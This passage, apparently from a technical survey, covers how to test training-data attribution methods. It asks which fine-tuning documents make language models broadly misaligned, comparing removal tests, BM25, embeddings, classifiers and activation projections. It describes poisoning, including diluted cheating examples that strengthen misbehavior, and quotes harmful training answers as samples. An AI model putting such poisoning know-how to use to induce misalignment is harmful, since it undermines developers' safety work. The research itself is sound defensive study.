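Top-only training starts from the same checkpoint and uses only the selected documents. Paulo and colleagues tried it with several fractions of the career advice dataset. With a single pass, training on 1% of the examples caused little misalignment, whichever examples they chose. This result reveals little about those 59 documents, since 4 steps are hardly any training. With 5%, the model reached roughly the rate of the full dataset, though the rate ranged from about 20% to as much as 60% depending on which 5% they used. Training on the top 20% of the list rather than the bottom 20% also produced noticeably different rates in all three datasets.

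When Paulo and colleagues repeated the documents to match the length of full training, training on only the top 1% recovered most of the misalignment, while training on only the bottom 1% barely raised the rate above the starting model's. Each set contains 59 examples of bad advice, and the model saw each example about a hundred times, so repetition alone can't explain why only one set made the model broadly harmful. Paulo and colleagues conclude that a small part of the data, between 1% and 5%, doesn't actively push the rate up.

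However, with larger selections, the model became misaligned even when it trained only on documents from the bottom of the list. A low rank means that a document contributes less than higher-ranked documents in this dataset, not that it is safe to train on.

As mentioned earlier, training on a random 5% of the data gave a slightly higher behavior rate than training on the full dataset, and adding more examples lowered the rate. A random subset has the same composition as the full dataset on average, so the most likely causes are shorter training, the learning-rate schedule or chance. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't assume that a smaller dataset lowers the behavior rate.

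Kowal and colleagues ran removal and top-only tests on datasets in which half the examples were harmful and half benign. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and had a judge score how "evil" the answers were from 0 to 100. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score. Training only on the top 10–20% often produced a much higher score than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the score was near 1 with the full dataset and about ten times higher with the selected examples. Part of this increase is expected, because leaving out the benign half removes examples that dilute the harmful ones.

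The insecure-code result also shows that the choice of test should depend on how strongly the model shows the behavior after training on the full dataset. If the full dataset produces a score near 1, removing the top-ranked documents can barely lower it, so even a perfect ranking would look useless. Training only on those documents could still raise the score. For a behavior whose rate is close to 100%, training only on the top-ranked documents can hardly raise the rate, but removing them may lower it.

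A null result from top-only training doesn't prove that the selected documents are irrelevant either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model only on examples of cheating on coding tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. When tested with that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When these examples made up 20% of the training data and the rest were clean examples without the instruction, the rate rose to 16%. The clean examples allowed the model to link the misbehavior to the instruction. Training only on the cheating examples would therefore have missed their effect.

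### Does the middle of the ranking mean anything?

Removal and top-only tests cover only the ends of the list. Their results would be the same if the dataset had a few examples that strongly promote misalignment, a few that counteract it, and a large middle where every example has the same effect. The order within that middle would then be meaningless, and a researcher choosing how much to delete would have no reason to remove the document at rank 2,000 before the one at rank 4,000.

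To check this, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, split them into ten sets of 590, and trained separate models on each set. Training takes the same number of steps on every set, so its length can't explain differences between them. Models trained on the top tenth were about 20 percentage points more misaligned than models trained on a random 10% of the data, and models trained on the bottom tenth were about 20 points less misaligned. Across the ten sets, misalignment generally rose with predicted influence, though not at every step.

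This is good evidence that the middle tenths don't all have the same effect, but it doesn't show that the exact order is right. Spread evenly over the nine steps between neighboring tenths, the 40 points would come to about 4.4 points per step. With 12 models per arm and the run-to-run spread assumed earlier, the standard error of a difference is about 1.9 points, so a reversal between two neighbors may be chance or a real error in the ranking. The middle needs its own test because the two extreme tenths can produce a clear trend by themselves. A simple test is to fit a line to only the middle six tenths and check whether it still slopes upward.

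The tenths design also measures what each tenth does on its own. Measuring how much the full dataset depends on a given tenth would require removing that tenth and training on the rest. The differences would probably be small, since removing the entire top 20% lowered the rate by only 5 points, and detecting them would require many more models.

### How well the models learned the narrow task

All these models learned to give bad career advice, and their broader misbehavior is a side effect. So a set of documents could rank low simply because it teaches bad career advice less effectively. Paulo and colleagues found some evidence of this. A model trained on the full dataset gave bad answers to career questions about 95% of the time, compared with slightly below 80% for a model trained on only the least influential 20%.

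This complicates the claim that the ranking finds documents that make bad advice spread to other topics, because some of the documents it finds teach bad advice strongly in the first place. That probably isn't the whole explanation. If the broad rate fell in the same proportion as the narrow one, it would go from 45% to about 38%, a drop of about 7 points, but the rate for the bottom tenth was about 20 points below the rate for a random tenth. The comparison is rough because the sets differ in size. Training on 20% of the data also takes 74 steps instead of 369, so the right baseline is the narrow rate after training on a random 20%, which separates the effect of the ranking from that of shorter training.

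One of the most influential answers advises a mobile developer who wants to move into scientific research to wait for NASA to invite them to be a lead scientist. Another recommends explaining an employment gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Among the least influential are two poor answers that someone might give in good faith. One recommends a beginner's course to an experienced software engineer who asked for advanced ones, and the other recommends basic Excel classes to a business analyst who asked about rigorous risk-analysis training.

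To find out what makes a document influential, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples on wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Overconfident and clearly wrong answers tended to have higher influence scores, but the correlation was only moderate. Selecting training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did. The paper does not convincingly explain why some documents are more influential than others.

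A test can also measure the unintended effects of removal. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on facts, removing the documents ranked highest by their best method, a variant of EK-FAC, lowered accuracy on the 50 target facts by 46 points. Accuracy also fell by about 14 points on other facts involving the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces when the target was a birthplace. Accuracy on unrelated facts changed by at most 4 points. Evidently, some of the removed documents had taught the model how to answer a type of question rather than one particular fact. The equivalent test for a behavior rate measures the narrow task, a few related behaviors and a few unrelated ones in every arm.

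### Comparison with a harmfulness classifier

A ranking that requires gradients and a curvature approximation should beat a tool that uses only the documents' text. Paulo and colleagues compared their ranking with WildGuard, an openly available model that classifies user requests and model answers as harmful or safe. WildGuard correctly labeled all the career examples as unsafe, but this didn't rank them, so the researchers sorted them by the probability WildGuard gave to the "unsafe" label.

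Removing the 20% of documents that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect on the misalignment rate, while removing the top 20% by influence score lowered it by about 5 points. Removing the 20% rated least harmful raised the rate to about 47%, compared with almost 55% for influence scores. WildGuard did better when the model trained only on selected documents. The misalignment rate then rose across the ten parts of its ranking, though usually less steeply than with influence scores. Paulo and colleagues point out that WildGuard's probabilities aren't calibrated for grading examples that are all harmful, and that better classifiers for this purpose may exist. Their result shows that influence scores contain information that WildGuard doesn't capture, though another classifier might capture it.

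They then made the task easier for WildGuard by mixing bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. They compared how well the two methods separate good from bad using AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random bad example above a random good one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). WildGuard scored 0.9998 and EK-FAC 0.9171. WildGuard correctly classified all the examples in its top and bottom 20%, compared with 96% of those EK-FAC selected.

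Removing EK-FAC's top 20% led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's, although WildGuard had removed more bad examples. Removing EK-FAC's bottom 20% led to slightly more misalignment than removing WildGuard's. Training on a random 20% of the mixture made the model misaligned. Training on either method's top 20% made it more misaligned, and training on either method's bottom 20% caused no misalignment.

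The methods differ little here because the overall mixture of good and bad data matters so much. Removing 20% of the data, all of it bad advice, lowers the share of bad advice from 50% to 37.5%, while EK-FAC's less accurate selection lowers it to 38.5%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that broad misalignment appeared once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was malicious, so a change in this range can alter the behavior regardless of which bad examples are removed. EK-FAC left one percentage point more bad advice in the data and still produced a slightly lower behavior rate, which suggests that it removed more consequential examples. A classifier can therefore separate good data from bad better than attribution does and still be less useful for deciding which bad examples matter most. Many papers evaluate attribution methods by their accuracy at finding labeled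 bad data, but that can't replace retraining.

### Using one model's ranking on another

Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten more models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with about 1 to 14 billion weights. They ranked documents by gradient cosine similarity because it is much faster than EK-FAC and largely agrees with it. All ten models became misaligned after training on the bad advice. When documents were ranked using each model's own gradients, removing the top 20% always gave a lower misalignment rate than removing the bottom 20%. The gap was sometimes smaller than for OLMo, but for most models it was larger than with WildGuard's ranking.

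The most influential examples often differ between models, though. On the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education advice, some pairs had a negative correlation. Correlations between seeds of one model were much higher, at 0.75 to 0.85, so training noise alone can't explain the differences.

Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo after removing the documents that other models ranked highest or lowest, because a correlation between scores can't show which model's ranking is right. Rankings from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B all worked to some extent, but OLMo's own ranking was generally better at both lowering and raising the misalignment rate. When they retrained Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own ranking again generally worked better than rankings from other models. A document's influence therefore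 depends partly on the model. If removing one model's top-ranked documents from another model's training data doesn't change the second model's behavior, the ranking may still be correct for the model that produced it.

Using a small model to rank the data for a larger one would save a lot of computing, but the results offer limited evidence that this works. Using a model from the same family didn't clearly help, and the best borrowed ranking sometimes came from a different family. Transfer also depended on direction. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, scores from the 14B model transferred best to the 7B model, but recovered only about half of the gap that the 7B model's own scores produced. Anyone who plans to borrow a ranking should test it on the intended pair of models, in the intended direction, before using it for a large training run.

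## Comparing with random selection, text similarity and content classifiers

A lower behavior rate after removing the top-ranked documents does not by itself show that the ranking was useful. Training on less data might lower the rate whichever documents are removed. Removing any documents on the same topic might lower it as much, or someone could have found the responsible documents just by reading them. To test these possibilities, a researcher can select the same number of documents at random, by text similarity or with a content classifier, retrain without each set and compare the rates. Tests that train only on the top-ranked documents need the same comparisons.

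### Matched random sets

A model trained on less data usually also takes fewer steps, so the fair comparison for removing top-ranked documents is removing the same number at random. *LoRIF* (2026) compared two rankings by removing equally many blocks of text under each, up to 58,146 of the 232,585 blocks in a small GPT-2 model's training data. Models that lose the same number of blocks take the same number of steps, so a difference between them reflects which blocks they lost, plus noise.

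A single random set is a weak control because models trained on different random sets also score differently. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on different selections of 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 instruction examples. Three random selections scored 60.9%, 59.4% and 60.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A set selected by similarity scored 61.2%, 1.8 points better than one random set but only 0.3 points better than another. The gradient method LESS scored 60.0%, within the range of the random sets.

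The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If a ranking carries no information, removing its top documents is like removing one more random set. With 19 random sets and one model per set, the chance that the ranked set gives the lowest rate of all 20 is 1 in 20. With one random set, it is 1 in 2. A researcher who can't train models for 19 sets but already plans twelve models per arm can draw a new random set for each of the twelve seeds. The spread between those models then reflects both the choice of documents and the randomness of training, and no additional models are needed.

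Matching the number of documents is enough when the documents are all alike, as in the career advice dataset. When they vary in length or come from several sources, a ranking may simply favor long documents or one source. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 documents are forum posts, and so are 800 of the 1,000 top-ranked ones. A plain random set of 1,000 would contain about 300 forum posts, so a difference between the arms might only mean that forum posts are worse than the rest. To build a matched set, one divides each source into a few length bands, counts the selected documents in each band, and draws that many at random from the same band. In this example, the matched set would also contain 800 forum posts.

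Both a plain random control and one matched by source are worth running. If removing the top-ranked documents lowers the rate more than removing a plain random set but no more than removing a matched one, the ranking has identified a bad source but adds little information about which documents within it matter. Deleting by source would have taken much less compute.

A ranking can also beat random removal reliably but by very little. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, therefore reports both how reliably the effect of removing the attributed images differs from that of random removal and how much the generated image changes. Random removal alone reduced the similarity between the original and regenerated images by about 2 to 3%. The equivalent for a behavior rate is to report the difference from the random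 arm in percentage points, with its interval, as well as whether it is significant.

### Similarity baselines

The documents that rank highest for harmful career advice might just be those whose wording is closest to the harmful answers. A search engine could have found them without gradients. The standard test is BM25, a formula from information retrieval that scores a document d by the words it shares with a query q:

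BM25(d, q) = Σₜ IDF(t) · c(t,d)(k + 1) / [ c(t,d) + k(1 − b + b·L_d/L̄) ]

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − nₜ + 0.5)/(nₜ + 0.5) )

The sum runs over the words t in the query. c(t,d) is the number of times t appears in document d, L_d is the document's length, L̄ is the average document length, and nₜ is the number of documents that contain t. Common settings are k = 1.2 and b = 0.75. Rare words count for much more than frequent ones. Among 5,900 documents, a word found in 10 of them has an IDF of 6.3, compared with 0.7 for a word found in 3,000. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, so in a document of average length, ten occurrences add slightly less than twice as much as one. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes BM25 as a bag-of-words method, which means it ignores word order.

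BM25 misses documents that express the same idea in other words. An embedding baseline can find them in three steps:

1. Run each training document d and each query q through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector e.
2. Compute the cosine similarity e(d)·e(q) / (‖e(d)‖ ‖e(q)‖).
3. Average over the queries and rank the documents.

The embedding model can be a separate one trained for search, such as Gecko, whose embeddings don't depend on the model being studied. Rep-Sim instead uses the studied model's own activations, usually from the last layer at the last token. These activations reflect what the model has learned, so beating Rep-Sim is stronger evidence for an attribution method than beating a search model.

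For a behavior rate, the natural queries are the sampled answers used to build the measurement function f. If f subtracts what harmful and harmless answers have in common, as Paulo and colleagues' version does, a fair baseline also subtracts a document's average similarity to the harmless answers. The choice of queries can matter more than the choice of method. When Jiao and colleagues used LESS to search for unsafe training examples, the detection score on one dataset was 0.72 with held-out unsafe examples as queries, but 0.006, about chance level, with the model's own unsafe answers. A fair comparison therefore uses the same queries for the ranking and the baseline.

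BM25 and embeddings do better on different kinds of text. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tested both on small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts. For each sentence a model generated, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues selected training passages with several methods, trained the model for one step on each method's passages, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed in either direction. On Wikipedia, BM25's top-ranked passage changed it by 159%, compared with 44% for Gecko embeddings and 1.6% for a random passage. On the literary texts, where style matters more, 20 passages from BM25 changed it by 104%, compared with 259% for Gecko and 43% for random passages. Giving harmful advice on any subject is probably more like a style than a fact, so an embedding baseline may be harder to beat than BM25.

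BM25 also does not measure whether a document agrees with the query. In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), the query stated that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, and one of the top three results was about a franchise that had sold more than 26 million units. BM25's precision and recall both fell by a wide margin when the queries were reworded, so outperforming it on reworded queries is only weak evidence that a method works.

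### Finding the fact and removing it

Most of the evidence on similarity baselines comes from factual recall, where researchers know which training documents state a fact. *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek et al., 2022) tested whether attribution methods could find these documents. Both gradient-based and embedding-based methods were less precise than BM25, which doesn't use the language model. An earlier version, *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), reports that attribution methods were much more competitive on synthetic data that expressed the facts in varied wording, and notes that BM25 isn't necessarily the best possible method.

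However, this test measures whether a method finds the documents that state the fact, while a removal test measures whether the model still knows the fact after retraining without them. Yu and colleagues ran both on the same data. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million weights, on about 1.56 million examples, which raised its accuracy on factual questions from 10.7% to 33.7%. The 50 facts in their removal test had 11,522 annotated proponents, so they let each method remove that many examples, 0.7% of the total, and compared the retrained models with models retrained on all the examples.

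| Examples removed | Share of annotated proponents removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts (points, ± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated proponents | 100% | 9 ± 3 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 ± 5 |
| Gradient dot product, original loss | 8% | 7 ± 3 |
| TRAK, original version | 13% | 8 ± 2 |
| EK-FAC, original loss | 17% | 30 ± 2 |
| Gradient dot product, changed loss | 17% | 22 ± 3 |
| TRAK, changed loss | 24% | 40 ± 4 |
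| EK-FAC, changed loss | 27% | 44 ± 2 |

Removing every document known to state the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing EK-FAC's selection lowered it by 30 to 44 points, even though that selection included at most 27% of those documents. Yu and colleagues note that the developers of TRAK, a gradient method that compresses gradients by random projection, saw the same pattern in 2023. BM25 was far better than TRAK at finding documents that state the facts, but removing TRAK's selection hurt accuracy more.

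The difference between BM25 and the annotated proponents may be chance. Yu and colleagues retrained only three models for each set, compared with eight for the other methods, and the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 5.8. The 15-point gap between BM25 and the original EK-FAC is less likely to be chance, at nearly three standard errors.

A model can still answer a question after every document that states the answer is removed from its training data. One reason is that some documents teach the model how to answer a type of question rather than one fact. The model may also have had partial knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning may have mainly taught it how to express that knowledge. A method can therefore be good at finding text relevant to a question but bad at finding text that affects the model's answer, or the reverse.

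The table also shows how much a gradient method depends on its loss. The usual cross-entropy loss for a token with predicted probability p is −log p. The changed loss is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Differentiating both gives

∇(−log p) = −∇p/p and ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]) = −∇p/[p(1 − p)]

so the cross-entropy gradient equals (1 − p) times the other one. If the model predicts a token with probability 0.99, its cross-entropy gradient is a hundred times smaller. A document that has taught the model a fact thoroughly can therefore get a very low score. For one document in Yu and colleagues' synthetic data, changing the loss moved it from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. The original version of TRAK did no better than BM25 in the removal test, but the changed version did far better. A researcher who finds that BM25 beats a gradient method may have found a fault in that version of the method.

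BM25 looks much stronger when the facts are completely made up. Yu and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-4B new functions with invented names and asked about their outputs. BM25 found essentially all the relevant documents, because the invented names appear in both the question and the documents. EK-FAC found 70% of them with one document per function and 45% with 50 documents per function. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the questions made EK-FAC worse.

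Jiao and colleagues also retrained models after removing documents, with similar results. On a dataset of 6,708 examples derived from Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50 for Llama 3.1 8B, while LESS placed only 4% there. But the model answered 39% of the questions correctly when retrained without BM25's ten highest-ranked examples and 29% when retrained without LESS's, so LESS did better on this test, as it did with the two smaller models.

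To stop methods from relying on shared words, Jiao and colleagues then planted false facts. For 20 pairs of names or words, they changed half of the relevant training examples, for example replacing Italy with Canada as the country where a cheese originated. They selected the questions to which the fine-tuned model always gave the planted answer and retrained without the ten highest-ranked examples for each pair. The rates below are the share of these questions that still got the planted answer after retraining.

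| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Rep-Sim | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | not run |

The gradient cosine and LESS beat BM25 on all three models, but the plain gradient dot product did worse than BM25 on both Llama models. These scores don't measure how much any of the removals achieved, because even a model retrained on exactly the same data would score lower than the original, as with Yu and colleagues' 50 facts. The comparison includes neither such a model nor one retrained after removing random documents. The averages are over five rounds of answers, apparently from one retrained model per method. LESS is a refinement of the gradient cosine, so the 22-point gap between them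 on the largest model suggests that the results are noisy.

### Classifiers, judges and known labels

Comparing with a content classifier, or with a language model that grades each document for the behavior, shows whether reading the documents would have been enough to find the ones that drive it. The grades must be fine enough to rank the documents, and WildGuard's labels were too coarse for the bad career advice. Xiao and Aranguri included a language-model judge among the baselines in their work on OLMo 2.

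Classifiers have the advantage of scoring documents by their content. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is below 0.01. WildGuard averaged 0.83 across three sets of unsafe examples, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for LESS, depending on the model. The researchers then added 66 to 121 safe refusals of similar harmful requests. WildGuard's score barely changed, at 0.82, but LESS fell to between 0.37 and 0.52, and Rep-Sim fell from 0.99 to 0.59 on Llama 3.1 8B. Similarity and gradient methods evidently have trouble distinguishing a harmful answer from a refusal of the same request. A researcher who deletes the top-ranked documents without reading them may therefore delete the examples that teach the model to refuse.

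When researchers know which documents are harmful, they can also retrain without all of them, which seems to set an upper limit on what removing documents by any ranking can achieve. Jiao and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B allow a comparison of the two kinds of removal. The table shows the share of answers that a judge gave the worst safety score, for each of the three sets of unsafe examples.

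| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, including the unsafe ones | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Without WildGuard's top 30 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Without Rep-Sim's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Without any unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

On XSTest, removing 30 examples chosen by LESS gave a bit more than half the improvement of removing all 66 unsafe examples. Removing 30 chosen by WildGuard gave no improvement, even though WildGuard was much better at finding unsafe examples there. LESS also gave a lower rate than WildGuard in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, that would happen about one time in 512.

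But the upper limit doesn't hold. On ToxicChat, removing 30 examples with LESS gave a rate more than 9 points lower than removing all 97 unsafe ones. On JailbreakBench, removing 30 examples with Rep-Sim raised the rate by 14 points. Removing 30 of about 10,000 examples shouldn't have that effect, so noise is the most likely cause. The XSTest rates are all multiples of 2%, as they would be if the judge scored only 50 answers, five for each of the ten questions that Jiao and colleagues held out as queries. If so, the ranking and the measurement also used the same questions, which favors LESS over a classifier that never saw them.

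Known labels give a true upper limit only if the labeled documents are the only source of the behavior and the measurement is precise. Invented facts nearly meet the first condition. When Jiao and colleagues left out the examples about their 20 pairs, the planted answers appeared in at most about 2% of cases. Real facts don't meet this condition, as Yu and colleagues' 9-point drop shows. Even for harmful content, the labels only mark documents as bad. A random set drawn entirely from the labeled harmful documents is therefore a useful extra control, because a ranking that beats it has identified the more consequential harmful documents.

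Two selections may also overlap heavily. If a classifier and an influence ranking each pick 1,180 documents and 900 are the same, the training sets of the two retrained models differ by only 280 documents on each side, and a test can easily miss a real difference between the methods. It is more informative to compare a model retrained without the 280 documents that only the classifier chose with one retrained without the 280 that only the influence ranking chose.

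Classifiers can even outperform the other selection methods. When Jiao and colleagues selected a tenth of a pool of web text for pretraining, a classifier that grades educational value led to an average accuracy of 50.6% on seven tests, compared with 50.3% for both gradient cosine and BM25 and 49.8% for random text. Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The gradient method needed roughly ten times as much computing as the classifier.

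### Projections compared with influence functions

Activation-based rankings are a stronger baseline for abstract behaviors than shared words. Kowal and colleagues compared four methods on two traits, "evil" and sycophancy, by retraining models without the documents ranked highest or lowest. Each trait corresponds to a direction v in the model's activations, which earlier research had extracted. The four rankings were:

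- Influence functions with EK-FAC, with f computed from the fine-tuned model's own most evil (or most sycophantic) answers.
- Concept Influence, which uses the same answers but replaces their loss with the strength of their activation along v.
- Projection difference, v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where a stands for the activations, y is the training answer to prompt x, and y′ is the model's own answer before fine-tuning.
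- Vector filter, v·a(x, y), which leaves out the model's own answer.

The two projections were enough when the training data resembled the behavior. For the evil trait, they did better than influence functions on misaligned opinions and bad medical advice. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, the projection difference gave the best results of all four methods on these two datasets. Kowal and colleagues suspect this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, so subtracting its own answer shows which examples would make it more so. For both traits on Llama 3.1 8B, influence functions did worse than the methods that use v.

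The vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples in the math mistakes dataset, which contains grade-school word problems from GSM8K with wrong solutions. In one of them, Natalia sells half as many clips in May as in April, and the answer doubles the number instead of halving it. Nothing in such a text sounds evil, so its activations presumably don't point in the evil direction, even though training on many such answers can make a model behave worse. The projection difference did better, but Kowal and colleagues consider the gradient-based methods more reliable when the training data is far from the behavior being measured. Concept Influence did best across the datasets for the evil trait in Qwen.

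The vector filter ran about 20 times faster than influence functions and the projection difference about 8 times faster, while Concept Influence took as long as influence functions. The real gap is larger, because the times for the gradient methods leave out computing the inverse curvature. The projections also need only the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can use them to anticipate problems before training, as Kowal and colleagues point out in a summary of their work. A reasonable procedure is to start with the projections and compute gradients if the data is from a very different domain or if the removal test fails.

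However, Kowal and colleagues don't describe a control that removes random examples, and they don't state how many models they trained per dataset. Half of each dataset was harmful, so removing a random tenth would leave the mixture unchanged on average and would probably have little effect. The large effects they report are therefore likely to be real. But a method could produce them just by telling harmful examples from benign ones, which a classifier can also do. Testing whether the rankings also identify the worst of the harmful examples would require a comparison with removing random examples from the harmful half.

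The missing control matters more in their experiment on real data. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on all the data raised the score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest also gave 67 on MTBench, with an evil score of 0.8.

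With 5% of the data, the model loses no capability and becomes less harmful. Training on a few random 5% sets would show how much of the improvement came from the vector filter. A random 5% might also reach 67, since a base model may need only a few hundred conversations to learn the format of an assistant. It would also train the model for a twentieth of the steps, which might by itself keep the evil score low. A difference of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale is hard to detect without several training runs.

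### Choosing the comparisons

| Doubt about the ranking | Comparison arm | Meaning if the top-ranked set does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Would less training data have the same effect? | Several random sets of equal size | No evidence that the ranking is informative at this budget |
| Does it just pick long documents or one source? | Random sets matched on length and source | Filtering by length or source would be enough |
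| Does it just match words? | BM25 with the same queries | A keyword search would be enough |
| Would any text with a similar topic or style do? | Embedding cosine with the same queries | A semantic search would be enough |
| Could someone find these documents by reading? | Classifier or language-model judge | The content alone identifies the documents |
| Are gradients worth their cost? | Activation projections | The cheaper ranking is enough for this behavior |
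| Does it only separate bad documents from good ones? | Random set from the documents with harmful labels | The ranking doesn't identify the worst of the bad documents |
| How much could removal achieve? | Removal of all documents with harmful labels | The ranking has reached the limit, if the labels cover every source of the behavior |

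## Fine-tuning tests when the original training run cannot be repeated

All the tests above retrain the model from a point before it saw the documents. This is practical for 5,900 fine-tuning examples but rarely for pretraining data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a model with eight billion weights trained on 365 million web documents twice, about 320 billion tokens in total. A removal test with twelve models per arm would need 24 such runs. Even with the much smaller GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of deleting 50 blocks of text, one at a time, from a set of 1,024. Many developers also keep their pretraining data private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the run even with enough compute.

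Researchers therefore use substitutes that take less compute. A true removal test shows how the finished model would have behaved if it had never seen the selected documents, but each substitute measures something different.

| Substitute | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tail-patch | Takes one more training step on a retrieved document | Does one more exposure make the output more likely? |
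| Replayed segment | Repeats a stretch of the original run with the documents replaced | Would the model have learned this by the end of the stretch without them? |
| Fine-tuning the finished model | Trains for many steps on the selected documents | Can these documents push the finished model towards the behavior? |
| Detection rate | Plants bad examples and counts how many the ranking finds | Does the ranking find documents already known to be bad? |

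### One training step on a retrieved document

The tail-patch test comes from the same paper as TrackStar, a method for ranking pretraining documents. TrackStar computes one gradient for a training document and another for a question with its answer. In each gradient, it divides the value for each weight by that value's typical size, uses random projection to compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers, and weakens the components that all the test questions share, such as those from their common template. The document's score is the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors.

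To test the ranking, the researchers trained the finished model for a single step on one retrieved document, using its pretraining settings, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They did this for the ten highest-ranked documents for each of 5,415 factual questions, such as which country Carleton College is in, and averaged the changes. The table compares rankings of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and of all 365 million web documents. "Fact found" is the share of questions for which at least one of the top ten texts states the fact.

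| Documents chosen by | Wikipedia: fact found | Wikipedia: change in probability | Web: fact found | Web: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation (sentences that state the fact) | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | – | – | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 41.3% | +0.71% | 39.3% | +1.95% |
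| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 found documents that state the fact far more often than TrackStar did, but a training step on TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. TrackStar's documents also raised it more than the annotated sentences did. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed documents from fine-tuning data, which makes this result more credible.

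However, the tail-patch test favors gradient methods over BM25. Under the single-step approximation behind *LESS*, the change the test measures is roughly the dot product of the document's gradient and the answer's gradient, ignoring the optimizer's rescaling. A method that ranks documents by a similar product should therefore do well on the test, whether or not those documents mattered in the original run.

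The gradient dot product is closest to what the test measures, yet it did worst on the web documents. Without normalization, it often retrieved long, irrelevant texts with large gradients. The researchers conclude that normalization removes noise from the scores. The test therefore does more than repeat the ranking formula, though it is still biased towards gradient methods.

*LoRIF* checked the tail-patch against retraining with GPT-2 small. For each attribution method, it summed the scores of the documents in each of 100 random halves of the training data, then correlated these sums with the outputs of models trained on each half. Methods that did better on this measure also did better on the tail-patch, and the relation was nearly linear. The main exception was Rep-Sim, which is based on activations. Most of the other results came from gradient methods with different settings, so they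 show that the tail-patch can rank gradient methods against each other. They provide little support for using the tail-patch to compare gradient methods with text search, as the TrackStar study did.

The result also depends on the step size. Pretraining settings are designed for very large batches that few researchers can reproduce, so *LoRIF* put the top-ranked documents together in one batch and tuned the learning rate by hand. It used 8 documents and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for OLMo 3 7B, and 48 documents and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Apertus 70B. Scores from different setups are therefore not comparable.

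For a behavior, the natural quantity to track is the measurement function f on answers that were not used in the ranking. One fine-tuning step is unlikely to change the behavior rate itself by more than the rate's sampling error.

### Replaying part of the original run

If the developer saved intermediate checkpoints, a researcher can repeat a stretch of the original training with some of the documents replaced. This requires the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the training data in its original order. The OLMo 2 models come with all three. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used the versions with one billion and seven billion weights.

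The researchers first looked for facts that the model learned during a given stretch of training, which was 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. A fact counted if the model first answered the question correctly at the end of the stretch and still did so at every checkpoint up to step 10,000 for the smaller model or step 30,000 for the larger one. They then replaced the documents in that stretch that mention both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France, with unrelated documents from the next stretch. Finally, they repeated the training from the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, training five models for each condition.

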